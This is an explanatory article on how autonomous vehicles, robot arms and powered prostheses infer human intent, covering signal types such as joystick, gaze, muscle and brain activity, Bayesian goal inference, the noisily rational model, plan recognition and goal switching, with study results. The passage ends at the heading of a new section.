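# Human intent as an input to autonomous vehicles and robots: inferring it, acting on it and checking it

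## What a person's intent is and how a machine uses it

Some vehicles and robots act on both a person's command and an estimate of what the person is trying to achieve, which engineers call the person's *intent*. The person may be a driver, a passenger, or someone steering a robot arm with a joystick. The machine needs the estimate because a command usually leaves out part of what the person means.

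A passenger in a driverless taxi might say "stop here" beside a bus lane. The words specify an action and a place. The passenger's immediate aim is to get out nearby, and the wider goal might be to reach a dentist's appointment across the road in four minutes. If the car brakes at once, it follows the instruction but may leave the passenger standing in front of a bus. Driving on to a free stretch of kerb 150 metres ahead would probably serve the passenger better, even though it departs from the instruction, unless the passenger walks with difficulty or is about to be sick.

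Local rules also affect how a car should act on the same passenger intent. In San Francisco, drivers may not drop anyone off in a transit lane, according to the city transport agency's guidance, SFMTA's *Muni Tips for Using Transit Lanes*. In London, TfL's *Parking information* allows taxi and private hire drivers to set passengers down in a bus lane, provided they stay only as long as that takes and cause no obstruction.

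Robotaxis have already stopped in bad places, both by their own choice and after riders asked to get out. A Cruise robotaxi let two reporters out at a bus stop just as a bus was trying to pull in, and the people waiting for the bus jeered, one of the reporters wrote in Fortune (2023). The car, not its riders, had chosen the spot. On two early Tesla robotaxi rides that Electrek described, the riders did ask to get out early. One car tried to let its rider out in the middle of a left-turn lane, and the other stopped in an intersection for about 55 seconds. Waymo's driverless taxis have a "Pull over" button with a looser meaning than "stop here". According to Waymo's *In-car features*, the car looks for a safe spot to stop unless the rider cancels the request.

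### Four levels of intent

Intent can have several levels, and a system can be right about one and wrong about another. The highest is the *goal*, the outcome the person wants, such as reaching a place or grasping an object. Next is the *manoeuvre*, a short driving action that serves the goal, such as a lane change, a turn or a stop. Below that is the *control input*, a particular turn of the wheel or push on a joystick. The fourth level is a preference about manner, such as fast or gentle, which can apply to any of the other three. In the Tesla rides, the cars got the manoeuvre right, since the riders did want to stop, but missed the goal of getting out somewhere sensible.

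Other schemes use similar levels. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) splits driving into strategic tasks (planning the trip), tactical tasks (manoeuvring in traffic) and operational tasks (holding the path, avoiding an obstacle), and leaves the strategic ones to the user. For robots that work in physical contact with people, *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) lists, from lowest to highest, the path and forces a person wants, goals such as handing over an object, and plans and preferences.

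Goals come in layers. *Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2026) records a trip's purpose and destination separately from the passenger's urgency, physical or emotional condition, travel preference and tolerance for risk. The car uses the purpose and destination to decide where to go, and the other four to choose an aggressive, standard or conservative driving style. Knowing the purpose also helps the car judge substitutes. If it knows only that the passenger wants a particular kerb, it can't judge whether another would do, but if it has the address of the dentist the passenger is visiting, it can work out that the next kerb is just as good. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (2024) uses similar layers. It models a person who has an overall plan, picks one part of it to get help with (all the books in the box, say) and then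 asks the robot for one particular book. The robot hears only this request and has to infer the rest.

Philosophers usually distinguish an intention from a wish by commitment, and *IntentVLM* (2026), a study of recognising intentions from video, likewise defines intentions as an agent's "committed plans or policies". A passenger who is still deciding whether to get out at this corner or the next has not committed to either. A system that gives each corner a probability of one half may be describing that indecision fairly well, or it may lack evidence about a choice the passenger has already made, and further observation helps only in the second case.

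### Signals, and the people who give them

Explicit signals are those a person makes to tell the machine something, such as a spoken command or a button press. Implicit signals, such as gaze, posture or the force of a hand on a shared load, come from whatever the person is doing anyway. A turn of the steering wheel can be both an explicit command about the angle of the tyres and an implicit clue that the driver is about to change lanes.

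Explicit signals can be unclear. *Vision and Language* (2026) points out that passengers say "right here" or "over there" without naming a lane or a landmark, and speech recognition can get a word wrong and change the instruction without the passenger knowing. In *HEIR*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the surrounding evidence helps. They recorded 17 people who wore eye-tracking glasses and asked a household robot for things in their own words. A model that reads both text and images then tried to work out, among other things, where the relevant objects were. From the words alone, it got the location right 20% of the time. The robot's own camera view brought that to 55%, the view from the person's glasses to 71%, and the measured point of gaze to 78%. Most of the gain therefore came from seeing the room at all. Gaze still added information that head direction did not,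 because accuracy stayed at 71% when the model assumed that people look at the middle of their view.

The evidence of intent also depends on who is giving it. A *driver* or *operator* uses the controls and so produces steady evidence, mostly at the level of control inputs. A *passenger* has a destination and opinions about the ride but no controls, so the evidence is sparse and mostly verbal. Without a human driver, the passenger also lacks the person who used to interpret that evidence. Luo and colleagues count this interpretation as part of a human driver's job, alongside controlling the car.

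The third role is the *remote helper*, who watches through the vehicle's cameras and steps in when it gets stuck. InsideEVs reported that a driverless Tesla in Austin kept circling a busy car park because traffic cones had closed the exit it was looking for, and that it needed remote help to get out. *SAE Update* (2021), from the standards body SAE International, distinguishes remote assistance, where the helper advises the vehicle, from remote driving, where the helper operates it. In both cases, helpers act on their own guess about what the passenger wants unless they ask the passenger. When the Tesla tried to let its rider out in the turn lane, remote support resumed the ride and the car found a nearby petrol station to stop at. The rider presumably didn't mind, but the stop was based on someone else's interpretation of "pull over".

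### Sense, infer, decide, check

Most systems that use intent repeat the same four steps. They *sense* the person and the surroundings, *infer* what the person is likely to want, *decide* what to do about it, and *check* whether the inference was right. *Towards Cognitive Collaborative Robots* (2025) describes intent recognition as the first two steps, perception followed by inference. Those two steps produce a guess about what the person wants, but the system still needs a rule for acting on it.

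The usual language for the inference step is probability. The machine's *belief* is the probability it currently gives to each goal the person might have. The belief it starts with, before the person has done anything, is the *prior*. In a taxi the prior might come from the address the passenger typed in, or from where people on that street generally get out. Then the person does something, and for each candidate goal the system works out a *likelihood*: how probable this behaviour would be if the person did have that goal. Bayes' rule says to multiply prior by likelihood, goal by goal, and then to scale the results so that they add up to one. In symbols,

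P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

where the bar means "given" and ∝ means "in proportion to". The result is the *posterior*, the updated belief, and it becomes the starting point when the next piece of behaviour comes in.

People often confuse the likelihood with the posterior. Nearly everyone who is about to leave a taxi looks at the kerb, so the likelihood of that glance, given a wish to get out, is high. But bored passengers look at the kerb too, so the glance should only slightly raise the belief that a passenger wants to get out. The size of the change depends on how much more probable the behaviour is under one goal than under the others.

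Calculating a likelihood requires a model of how people behave. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) uses the *noisily rational* model, in which people usually, but not always, choose actions that serve their goal. Under this model, a person guiding a robot arm tends to choose efficient movements toward their goal. If there are two objects on a table, a hand path that would be a long detour to one is evidence that the person wants the other, even when the hand is nearer the first. The same rule turns these comparisons into a probability for each object. It divides probability only among the goals on its list, so the probabilities will still add up to one if the person wants something else.

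What the machine should do depends on both its belief about the person's intent and the harm each mistake could cause. Driving fifty metres too far annoys a taxi passenger, while stopping in a live lane can injure one, so the taxi needs stronger evidence to stop there than to keep driving. A machine can act, do nothing, help partway, wait for more evidence or ask the person. It also has to consider whether the action is possible. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on how driverless cars should respond to human instructions in emergencies, suggests that future vehicles may have to judge whether "pull over here" is feasible, lawful and safe before they plan a path.

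A system can check its reading of a person's intent before or after it acts. Before acting, it can ask for *confirmation*, the person's explicit approval. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model, a program trained on text that can interpret and produce free-form language, rewords each request as one of three instructions (drive faster, drive more carefully or stop) and asks the passenger whether that is correct. A confirmation covers only what the question contains, so a passenger who said "stop here" would be asked only about stopping and would truthfully answer yes, though the instruction no longer included where to stop. After acting, the system checks by watching what the person does next, for instance whether a driver pulls the wheel back the other way.

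### Who is driving

How much a wrong inference matters depends partly on who is responsible for the driving. SAE International calls its Levels 1 and 2 "driver support systems", which include features that steer within a lane or hold a distance to the car in front. The human is still the driver, has to watch the road, and can correct a bad guess on the spot. At Levels 3 to 5, "automated driving systems" perform the complete driving task while switched on, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over on request. Systems that only warn the driver fall outside these levels, but they may need to infer intent just as much, because a lane-departure warning is useless if it sounds every time the driver means to change lanes. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global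 regulations for automated driving systems, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. Under the January draft, an active system performs the full tactical and operational functions, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The person in such a car mostly decides the goal and the manner of driving, and occasionally requests a manoeuvre, whereas in a car with driver support the person's intent matters for everything from the goal down to the steering.

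### From radioactive cranks to spoken commands

Dragan and Srinivasa trace machines that compensate for imprecise commands to 1963, when Goertz proposed remote manipulators for radioactive material that could turn a crank even if the operator's movements were inexact. Later designs used software guides to keep a tool near a set path, or force fields to push an arm away from obstacles. Some robots finished a grasp by themselves once the hand was close enough. In most of these systems, the robot either had the operator's goal in advance or chose from a few predefined paths. Researchers studied how to infer goals mostly in a different branch of AI, *plan recognition*, which tries to work out a person's plan from their actions so far.

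Dragan and Srinivasa combined prediction and assistance in a robot that predicts the user's goal from the movement so far and then blends its own motion with the user's. The proportion of each should depend on how certain the prediction is, and the rule that sets it is called *arbitration*. Control in which both the person's inputs and the machine's actions move the robot is called *shared autonomy*. Research on cars developed in parallel. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (2020), a review, repeats an older requirement that driver and vehicle each understand the other's intents. Most of the prediction work attempts less than this.

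The newest strand of research is on language, and researchers have built datasets such as Talk2Car and doScenes that pair spoken-style instructions with driving scenes. Using doScenes, *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2026) showed that passengers' instructions measurably change the path a driving model plans. By late 2026, the system in *Jev with Foresight* (2026) fulfilled 93% of the intents behind a fixed set of free-form commands in its test scenes.

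### Nobody observes the intent itself

A figure like 93% depends on how the testers judged what the passenger wanted. *Jev with Foresight* counted a request to go faster or slower as met if the car's average speed changed by at least 2 metres per second. This is a sensible rule, but it is only a stand-in for the passenger's intent. Intent is "not directly observable", as Luo and colleagues put it, so both the machine and the people who test it have to infer it from behaviour.

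Researchers measure intent in various indirect ways. In *Identifying Modes of Intent from Driver Behaviors in Dynamic Environments* (Driggs-Campbell and Bajcsy, 2015), drivers in a simulator labeled their own intent as they drove. The labels come from the drivers themselves, but labeling while driving may change how they drive. Luo and colleagues collected questionnaires and interviews from 226 adults, used a language model to extract each passenger's state from these accounts, and had passengers review the final driving objectives. Participants gave the accounts outside the car, and people do not always ask on the road for what they said they would want.

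Zhang and colleagues had annotators decide what each person meant from the speech, the video and the gaze recording. The model given the gaze recording was therefore scored against answers based partly on that same recording, so some of its advantage reported above may come from matching the annotators' judgments rather than from inferring more accurately what the speaker wanted.

Dragan and Srinivasa avoided the labelling problem by assigning the goal. They asked each of eight users to grasp the farther of two objects, so they knew the right answer on every trial. But the users were following an instruction and had no reason to hesitate or change their minds. A system in service has no assigned goal to compare its inference with. The passenger who gets out without a word at the kerb 150 metres further on may have wanted to stop there, or may not have thought it worth objecting.

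## Choosing the signals to read: controls, eyes, muscles and brain activity

A machine cannot observe intent directly, so its designer has to choose which signs of it to measure. The choice depends on what level of intent a signal reveals, how early it does so, how often it misleads, and how much equipment and intrusion measuring it requires. Brain activity can give the earliest warning of a movement, but it often misleads, and measuring it is intrusive and takes a lot of equipment.

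### Joystick and hand motion

Reading a joystick push requires nothing extra, because the machine already uses it for control. The immediate command is also hard to misread, since a push to the left means the person wants the arm to go left now. Working out the goal takes longer, because several objects may lie to the left, and the machine must have their locations before it can use the direction to infer which one the person wants.

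*GUIDER* (Kenny, Contreras and colleagues, 2026) recorded one operator using a joystick and camera view to steer a robot arm, without automated help, through tasks such as making tea and fetching medicine. The researchers then replayed the recordings through software that finds graspable objects in the camera image and gives each a starting probability of being the target. As the arm moves, the software raises the probability of objects that fit its approach and lowers that of the others. The right object was among the candidates in all 20 grasps. On average the software settled on it after 3.7 seconds, about 50 seconds before the operator first tried to grasp it.

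That margin is large partly because the operator was slow, taking between 23 and 96 seconds to attempt a grasp. In three of the 20 grasps, the software also predicted the right target before the operator's motion could have contributed, so some of its success came from the camera image. One of those three targets was a tea bag among similar tea bags, and its prediction stayed correct for only 67% of the remaining time. Vision also took most of the computing time, with scene analysis taking nearly five seconds and updating the probabilities after a movement taking about 0.15 milliseconds.

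### Gaze

An eye tracker produces a stream of points, many of them useless. In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026) separate *fixations*, when the eye rests on something, from *saccades*, the quick jumps in between, during which people see very little. They keep a stretch of gaze only if the eye turns at less than 30 degrees per second for at least 100 milliseconds. The software then uses a bell-shaped curve to calculate the fixation's likelihood for each object on its list, so a fixation counts strongly towards objects close to it and hardly at all towards distant ones.

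People also look at things they don't want, which this approach ignores by treating every steady look as a sign of wanting. Someone reaching for a mug, for example, looks at the wine glass they are trying not to knock over. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review of one research group's experiments, concludes that a single fixation is too little evidence to judge whether an object matters to the person, even with brain recordings added. Combining many fixations works better. When people scanned a mosaic of images of two kinds, software could reliably tell which kind interested them, although it often misjudged single images.

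Gaze can identify an object, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' household recordings, without showing whether the person wants it fetched or thrown away. The eye-tracking equipment depends on the setting. Genua and colleagues' operators watched the robot on a screen, so a tracker fixed to the monitor was enough. A person walking around a kitchen would probably need to wear eye-tracking glasses.

### Muscle signals

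Electromyography (EMG) uses electrodes on the skin to record the small voltages that muscles produce when they contract. Powered prosthetic legs are a demanding use of EMG because walking on the flat and climbing stairs need different motor behaviour, so the controller has to predict what kind of step is coming. *Ambulation Mode Classification of Individuals with Transfemoral Amputation through A-Mode Sonomyography* notes that a wrong prediction may bend the knee when it should be straight. Early powered legs avoided the need for prediction by making the wearer slow down, press a button on a key fob or swing the hip in an exaggerated way.

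In *Intuitive Control of a Powered Prosthetic Leg During Ambulation*, Hargrove, Young and colleagues (2015) compared two ways of predicting the next step. Seven people with amputations at or above the knee walked a circuit of level ground, ramps and stairs on a powered leg. One controller used a snapshot from 13 mechanical sensors in the leg. The other added electrodes over nine thigh muscles and tracked how the signals had changed during the stride. Neither the walkers nor the staff instructing them knew which controller was running. The second controller misjudged 7.9% of steps, compared with 14.1% for the first.

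Nobody noticed when the leg confused level ground with an upward ramp, but any mistake on the stairs forced the person to stop. Mistakes also came in clusters, and with the fuller system the error rate was 5.7% after a correct step and 24.3% after an error. The 7.9% average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how safe the leg is on stairs.

A decade later, commercial powered legs still did not use muscle signals, according to *Real-time locomotion mode detection in individuals with transfemoral amputation and osseointegration* (Ahkami, Kristoffersen and Ortiz-Catalan, 2025). Sweat, shifting electrodes and movement between the limb and its socket degrade the recording. The researchers tested five people whose prostheses attach to an implant in the bone instead of a socket.

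Their software takes 300 milliseconds of signal each time the heel lands or the toe lifts, and divides it into four overlapping windows. It summarizes each muscle's signal with a few numbers, such as its average size and how often it crosses zero, and adds similar summaries from motion sensors and a force sensor under the heel. A classifier trained on that person's walking uses these numbers to assign each window to a type of step, and a majority vote among the windows determines the final choice. The software also rules out implausible sequences, such as going straight from climbing stairs to descending a ramp.

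On recorded data, the error rate was 25% with muscle signals alone, 8% with motion sensors alone and 5% with both. When the software ran live, the average error rose to 11.6%, ranging from 1.2% for one participant to 23% for another. The software was also late on average for seven of the eight kinds of transition. It recognised the start of a stair climb about 1.1 seconds after the toe had left the ground, too late to help with that step. Some of the delay may be because the experimenter marked the transitions by hand, and some because the software decided only at heel contact and toe-off. The participants wore their ordinary unpowered legs, so a wrong prediction couldn't trip them, but they also couldn't feel it and adapt.

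*Using EMG Biofeedback to Restore Closed-Loop Neural Control* describes another approach, direct control, in which the strength of the remaining muscles' activity drives the prosthetic joint continuously. The leg doesn't classify the type of step, so it can't misclassify one. *Myoelectric control of robotic lower limb prostheses* points out that the wearer's own nervous system then has to correct errors, and wearers may need training for that.

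### Brain signals

Electroencephalography, or EEG, records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *EEG potentials predict upcoming emergency brakings during simulated driving*, Haufe and colleagues (2011) used EEG to detect braking before the driver's foot reached the pedal. Eighteen people in a simulator drove 20 metres behind a car at 100 km/h, and the car ahead braked hard every 20 to 40 seconds. The researchers recorded EEG at 64 points on the scalp, muscle activity in the right leg and pedal movements, and trained a classifier to distinguish these emergencies from normal driving.

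The brain signals reached a given accuracy sooner than the muscle signals, and the muscle signals sooner than the pedals. A simulated assistant using both brain and muscle signals detected the braking 130 milliseconds earlier than one using the pedals alone, enough to shorten the braking distance by 3.66 metres. The group later found similar results with 20 people in a real car on a test track.

The classifier detected the brain's response to the flash of the brake light, its response to the light's importance, and its preparation of the foot movement. Only the last of these concerns what the driver is about to do. A forward-facing camera can also detect a brake light, without anyone wearing a cap, but the brain recording adds evidence that this driver has noticed the light and is getting ready to brake.

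A driver who prepares to brake may not go on to brake. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* describes a game in which ten people pressed a floor button with one foot while a computer tried to detect the preparation and show a red light in time to stop them. They rarely moved if the light came more than 200 milliseconds before their muscles became active. If it came later, they often started to move but could sometimes stop before pressing the button. The earliest brain signals therefore predict a movement that the person can still cancel, and a driver might decide to steer around an obstacle instead. Tightening the seat belts, one response the review suggests, is a safer use of such a signal than braking because it does little harm if the driver does something else.

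Later studies tested detection in harder conditions and with simpler equipment. Hernández, Martinez Mozos and colleagues (2018), in *EEG-Based Detection of Braking Intention Under Different Car Driving Conditions*, could still detect braking when drivers were stressed, tired or busy with extra work. Nguyen and Chung (2019), in *Detection of Driver Braking Intention Using EEG Signals During Simulated Driving*, used an eight-channel headset on ten people and reported 91% accuracy about 600 milliseconds before braking. This lead time is not directly comparable with Haufe's 130 milliseconds, which is the gain over a detector that reads the pedals.

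Accuracy in a simulator full of emergencies is also a poor guide to how often a detector would raise false alarms on an ordinary road. If it classified each second of driving separately and mistook 1% of normal seconds for emergencies, it would raise 36 false alarms an hour, while the driver might go months without a real emergency.

Brain activity can also show that a machine has already made a mistake. People produce a characteristic response, the *error-related potential*, when they see something go wrong. Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues (2017), in *Correcting robot mistakes in real time using EEG signals*, had people without special training watch a robot choose between two objects, and used this response to correct its choice. The robot ended up with the right object 64.88% of the time, against 50% by chance, according to Forbes' *Robot Makes Mistake, Human Notices* (2017). When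 the robot misreads the first response, people produce a second one that is easier to detect. The system could not yet use this second response in real time, but one of the researchers told Robohub that accuracy might exceed 90% if it could. The method also relies on there being only two objects, since rejecting one of ten would still leave nine to choose from.

Wearing an electrode cap is a lot to ask of people who can use a joystick, but it may be worthwhile for those who can't. *Towards Implicit Interaction in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Stampf, Colley and Rukzio, 2022), a review of 82 papers, describes several systems that let paralysed people choose a turn or a change of speed through EEG, which the automation then carries out. The person usually makes the choice by concentrating on an external stimulus, so it is an explicit command and interpreting the brain activity takes much less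 guesswork.

| Signal | What it reveals | How early | How it misleads | Equipment and intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick or hand motion | The control input at once; the goal after some movement | 3.7 s into the task on average (Kenny and colleagues) | Several objects may lie in the same direction | Existing controls, plus a camera to locate objects |
| Gaze | The object or place that has the person's attention | Possibly before the hand moves | People look at obstacles and distractions | A tracker on a screen, or glasses |
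| Muscle activity | The next step or limb movement | From 0.3 s before to 1.1 s after the change of step, averaged by type of transition (Ahkami and colleagues) | 25% errors alone, 5% with motion sensors, on recorded data (Ahkami and colleagues) | Electrodes on the skin and a personal training session |
| Brain activity before a movement | A movement in preparation | 130 ms sooner than the pedals, with muscle signals included (Haufe and colleagues) | The person can still cancel the movement | An electrode cap or headset |
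| Brain response to an error | That the machine's choice looks wrong | Only after the machine has shown its choice | About 35% of final choices still wrong (Salazar-Gomez and colleagues) | An electrode cap |

### What a second signal adds

Suppose an assistive robot arm starts out considering a mug and a bottle equally likely. The person pushes the joystick in a direction that is twice as probable if they want the mug, which raises the belief in the mug to 67%. They also look at a spot that is three times as probable if they want the mug. Genua and colleagues combine signals by multiplying the likelihoods:

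P(push and look | goal) = P(push | goal) × P(look | goal)

This makes the mug six times as probable as the bottle, or 86%. The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent once the goal is fixed. If the person looked at the mug only because the gripper was heading towards it, the look follows from the push and adds nothing about the goal. The belief should then stay at 67%, but the machine would still arrive at 86% and might act on it.

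In Hargrove and colleagues' recorded data, muscle signals and the history of the stride probably corrected many of the same errors. The error rate with mechanical sensors alone was 6.3%. Adding muscle signals alone cut it by 2.5 percentage points, and adding the history of the stride alone cut it by 2.1. Adding both left 2.9% errors, but would have left 1.7% if they had corrected entirely different ones. A poor signal can still help if it fails at different moments. In Ahkami and colleagues' test, motion sensors were wrong 8% of the time, and adding muscle signals improved the results even though those signals were wrong a quarter of the time.

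Gaze and brain activity seem to complement each other. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* reports that each carries information the other lacks: the eye tracker shows which object someone looked at, and the brain response helps to show whether it was the one they were looking for. Different signals can come from the same sensor, though. One system in Stampf and colleagues' review estimates skin conductance from images of the face. If a car already reads emotion from the same images, that estimate adds little independent evidence, and bad lighting could spoil both.

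A weak signal should usually shift the belief without reversing it. If the arm puts the probability that the user wants the mug at 86%, and then detects an error response with a detector that is right 65% of the time whether the arm's choice is right or wrong, that probability should fall to about 76%. Switching to the bottle would usually be a mistake.

### What continuous monitoring records

Equipment that reads intent continuously also collects other personal data. The studies that Stampf and colleagues reviewed inferred stress, fatigue, anxiety and frustration from signals inside the car, and some identified the user or predicted destinations from recorded routes. Little of this is intent, since a drowsy passenger may want to stay awake or go to sleep, and a stressed one may be reacting to the traffic or to a phone call. To resolve these ambiguities, Stampf and colleagues propose adding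 information about the person's mood, traits and preferences, so the car would need even more personal data to interpret what it had already collected.

The least bothersome sensors may be the easiest to forget. Passengers notice an electrode cap, but they may not notice electrodes in the seat back that measure the heart, or a camera that monitors the face throughout a journey. People who know about the sensors may change their behaviour. For example, once passengers learn that looking at the kerb makes the taxi slow down, some will do it on purpose and others will avoid looking out of that window.

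Designers can store less data by processing signals on the device and discarding the raw recordings. In Hargrove and colleagues' prosthetic leg, a small processor built into the muscle-signal amplifier predicted the next type of step. A gaze system could likewise pass on only the object a person looked at and delete the eye images. Some recording is hard to avoid, though, because a classifier fitted to one person needs data from that person. Ahkami and colleagues needed 30 to 45 minutes of walking from each participant.

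A designer can also leave a sensor out. Genua and colleagues' system, which used eye tracking and a joystick, took 2.6 seconds on average to reach 90% confidence about which object the operator intended. The researchers had not yet compared it with a joystick-only version, so it is not known whether the eye tracking was needed.

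## Turning behaviour into a probability for each goal

Once a designer has chosen the signals, the machine has to turn a signal such as a push on a joystick into a probability that the person wants a particular object. Most methods are versions of *inverse planning*, which assumes that the person is acting to reach some goal and works out which goal best explains the actions. An ordinary planner works in the other direction, from a goal to the actions that would reach it.

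Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed this as an account of how people understand each other. In their first experiment, 16 volunteers watched a dot move through a maze and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three letters. When the dot went around a wall, the volunteers rated letter B less likely if the wall had a gap in it, since a dot heading for B could have taken the short cut. The dot moved the same way in both cases, so the evidence its movement gave about the goal depended on what else it could have done.

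### From costs to probabilities

Under the noisily rational model, the likelihood of an action is

P(action | state, goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

The state is the current situation, such as where the arm and the objects are. The cost is the time, distance or effort involved if the person takes this action and then finishes the task as well as possible. The function exp(x) is the number e, about 2.72, raised to the power x, so every extra unit of cost divides an action's probability by the same factor. The designer sets β, which determines how large that factor is. For each goal, the machine then scales the results so that the probabilities of all the available actions add up to one.

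Suppose a robot arm has a cup on its left and a plate on its right, and assigns each a prior probability of 0.5 of being the user's goal. The user can push the joystick left, straight ahead or right. The costs of these pushes are 0, 1 and 2 respectively if the user wants the cup, and 2, 1 and 0 if the user wants the plate. Only the differences between costs matter, so the best push for each goal can have a cost of zero.

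With β = 1, the three pushes for the cup get weights of 1, 0.37 and 0.14, which add up to 1.50. Someone who wants the cup therefore pushes left 67% of the time, straight 24% and right 9%. Someone who wants the plate pushes left only 9% of the time. If the user pushes left, Bayes' rule gives

P(cup | left) = (0.67 × 0.5) / (0.67 × 0.5 + 0.09 × 0.5) = 0.88

This probability becomes the prior for the next push, and a second left push raises it to 0.98. A straight push is equally likely under both goals, so it would leave the probability unchanged.

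### How reliable the person is

β stands for how reliably the person's actions serve their goal. At zero the model treats every push as random, and the arm can never learn anything from them. At a very high β the model treats the person as almost incapable of a wrong push.

| β | Chance of a left push if the user wants the cup | Chance of a left push if the user wants the plate | Belief in the cup after one left push | Belief in the cup after two left pushes |
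|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.998 | above 0.999 |

If β is wrong, the arm's probabilities will be wrong too. Suppose the arm uses β = 1, but its user has a tremor and pushes the way the model predicts for β = 0.3. After two left pushes, the arm calculates a 98% probability that the user wants the cup, but the true probability is only 77%. If it starts helping at 95%, it will reach for the wrong object almost one time in four in this situation. Setting β too low is safer but slower. If the arm uses β = 0.3 for a user whose true value is 1, it needs five left pushes to pass 95%, when two would have been enough.

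Designers can estimate β from recorded behaviour. In *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, Jain and Argall used data from a pilot experiment with an assistive arm to choose the β that gave the lowest *log-loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the software gave to the true goal. Log-loss penalises confident mistakes most. Their value, 0.045, can't be compared with those in the table because they measured cost differently, by how far the user's push pointed away from the direction the arm's own controller would have chosen. They used one value for everybody and left fitting it to each user for later. The participants in their main study were able-bodied novices, and people with motor impairments, for whom such an arm is intended, may need a very different β.

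The right value of β also depends on how often the machine updates its probabilities. Someone who holds a joystick to the left for a tenth of a second has made one decision, but an arm that reads the joystick fifty times a second gets five samples. If it counts them as five separate pushes with β = 1, the probability it assigns to the cup rises from 50% to above 99.99%. A lower β makes each sample count for less, so a value fitted at the arm's real update rate can partly correct for this double counting.

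### Scoring a whole sequence of actions

For tasks with many steps, it can be easier to score everything the person has done so far at once. In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, showed how to do this with ordinary planning software. For each goal, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that doesn't. If the first costs Δ more than the second, then

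P(observed actions | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

In one of Ramírez and Geffner's examples, an agent wanders across a grid with six possible destinations. After six steps, the shortest route to destination A that includes the observed moves is 3.17 units longer than the shortest one that avoids them. For C, the difference is only 0.83 units. With β = 1, the moves have a probability of 4% under A and 30% under C, so they point much more strongly to C. Their earlier method accepted only perfectly efficient plans, so it would have ruled out all six destinations, including the one the agent eventually reached.

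Comparing the two plans also takes into account what the agent could have done instead, as with the gap in the wall. Suppose an agent can't move diagonally, and its three possible destinations lie straight ahead, ahead to the left and ahead to the right. A first step forward is on a shortest route to all three. But an agent heading for the left or right destination could just as well have started with a sideways step, so the forward step makes the destination straight ahead more likely.

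Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on problems such as guessing which of 20 words someone was spelling with lettered blocks. When the software was given a tenth of the actions, the right word was always among those it ranked highest, but on average six words tied for first place. With half the actions, about two words tied. Finding exact costs for all 20 words took 20 to 35 minutes. A faster planner that stopped at the first plan it found took under a minute, but with half the actions it ranked the right word highest only 54% of the time. Problems with two goals took about a second.

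The method also uses only the best plan of each kind. If a goal has four equally good plans and the observed actions fit one of them, the method gives those actions a probability of a half, although a quarter would be more accurate.

### When the person changes their mind

The calculations so far assume that the goal stays the same. After five left pushes with β = 1, the probability the arm assigns to the cup is above 99.99%. If the user then decides to take the plate, five right pushes only bring that probability back to 50%.

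Designers can avoid this by allowing the goal to switch with a small probability, *s*, at each step. Before each new push, the arm mixes its beliefs:

P(cup now) = (1 − s) × P(cup before) + s × P(plate before)

With s = 0.1, five left pushes raise the cup's probability to 98%. One right push then lowers it to 51%, and a second lowers it to 12%, with the plate at 88%. Without switching in the model, the cup would still be at 99.8% after both right pushes. The drawback of switching is that an accidental right push also lowers the cup to 51%, because a slip looks the same as the start of a change of mind. The value of s also has to suit the update rate. At ten updates a second, s = 0.1 implies that the user changes goals about once a second.

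A model that leaves out goal changes can account for them only as noise. When Baker and colleagues fitted such a model to their volunteers' ratings, it did best with a low β of 0.5, and its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.82. Letting the goal change raised the correlation to 0.97 and the best β to 2. A simple rule based only on the dot's latest movement reached 0.96, because most paths pointed clearly to one letter. It did worse where the latest steps fitted two letters equally well and only the earlier route distinguished them.

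In a second experiment, volunteers saw a whole path and judged which letter the dot had "in mind" at an earlier point. The figure for the fixed-goal model was only 0.57, against 0.95 for the model that allowed goal changes. These experiments are good evidence that people infer goals in roughly this way, but they can't show how often such inferences are right, because the dots had no real goals.

Jain and Argall tested their methods with twelve novices, who used a joystick to steer a robot arm to various objects and in some trials changed their target on the way. One of the methods, which allowed for switching with s = 0.1, used both the distance to each object and the direction of the user's pushes. They compared it with a method from Dragan and Srinivasa that assumes one fixed goal and measures how much of a detour the arm has made towards each object since the start. The fixed-goal method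 usually found the target sooner, but after a change of mind it was often confidently wrong. The method with switching had a significantly better log-loss in those trials, though the two did not differ significantly in how much of the time they were right. Since the methods also used different evidence, switching may not explain the whole improvement.

The same twelve people also watched replays of an expert steering the arm and said which object it was heading for. The software with switching identified the right object more of the time than they did, partly because they more often said they weren't sure.

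The choice of evidence can also affect how quickly the goal probabilities change. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, combine two measures of how well the user's commands match each goal. One compares the last six commands with what the robot would have done, which is steady but slow to respond to a new goal. The other compares only the current direction, which responds at once but also reacts to every small movement. In a test with 12 people, ordinary assistance based on this combination worked poorly when users went back and forth between objects. Their commands disagreed with the robot's more than when the robot gave no help. The users changed targets on a signal, so the test doesn't show how often people change their minds on their own.

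### Learning what the person counts as a cost

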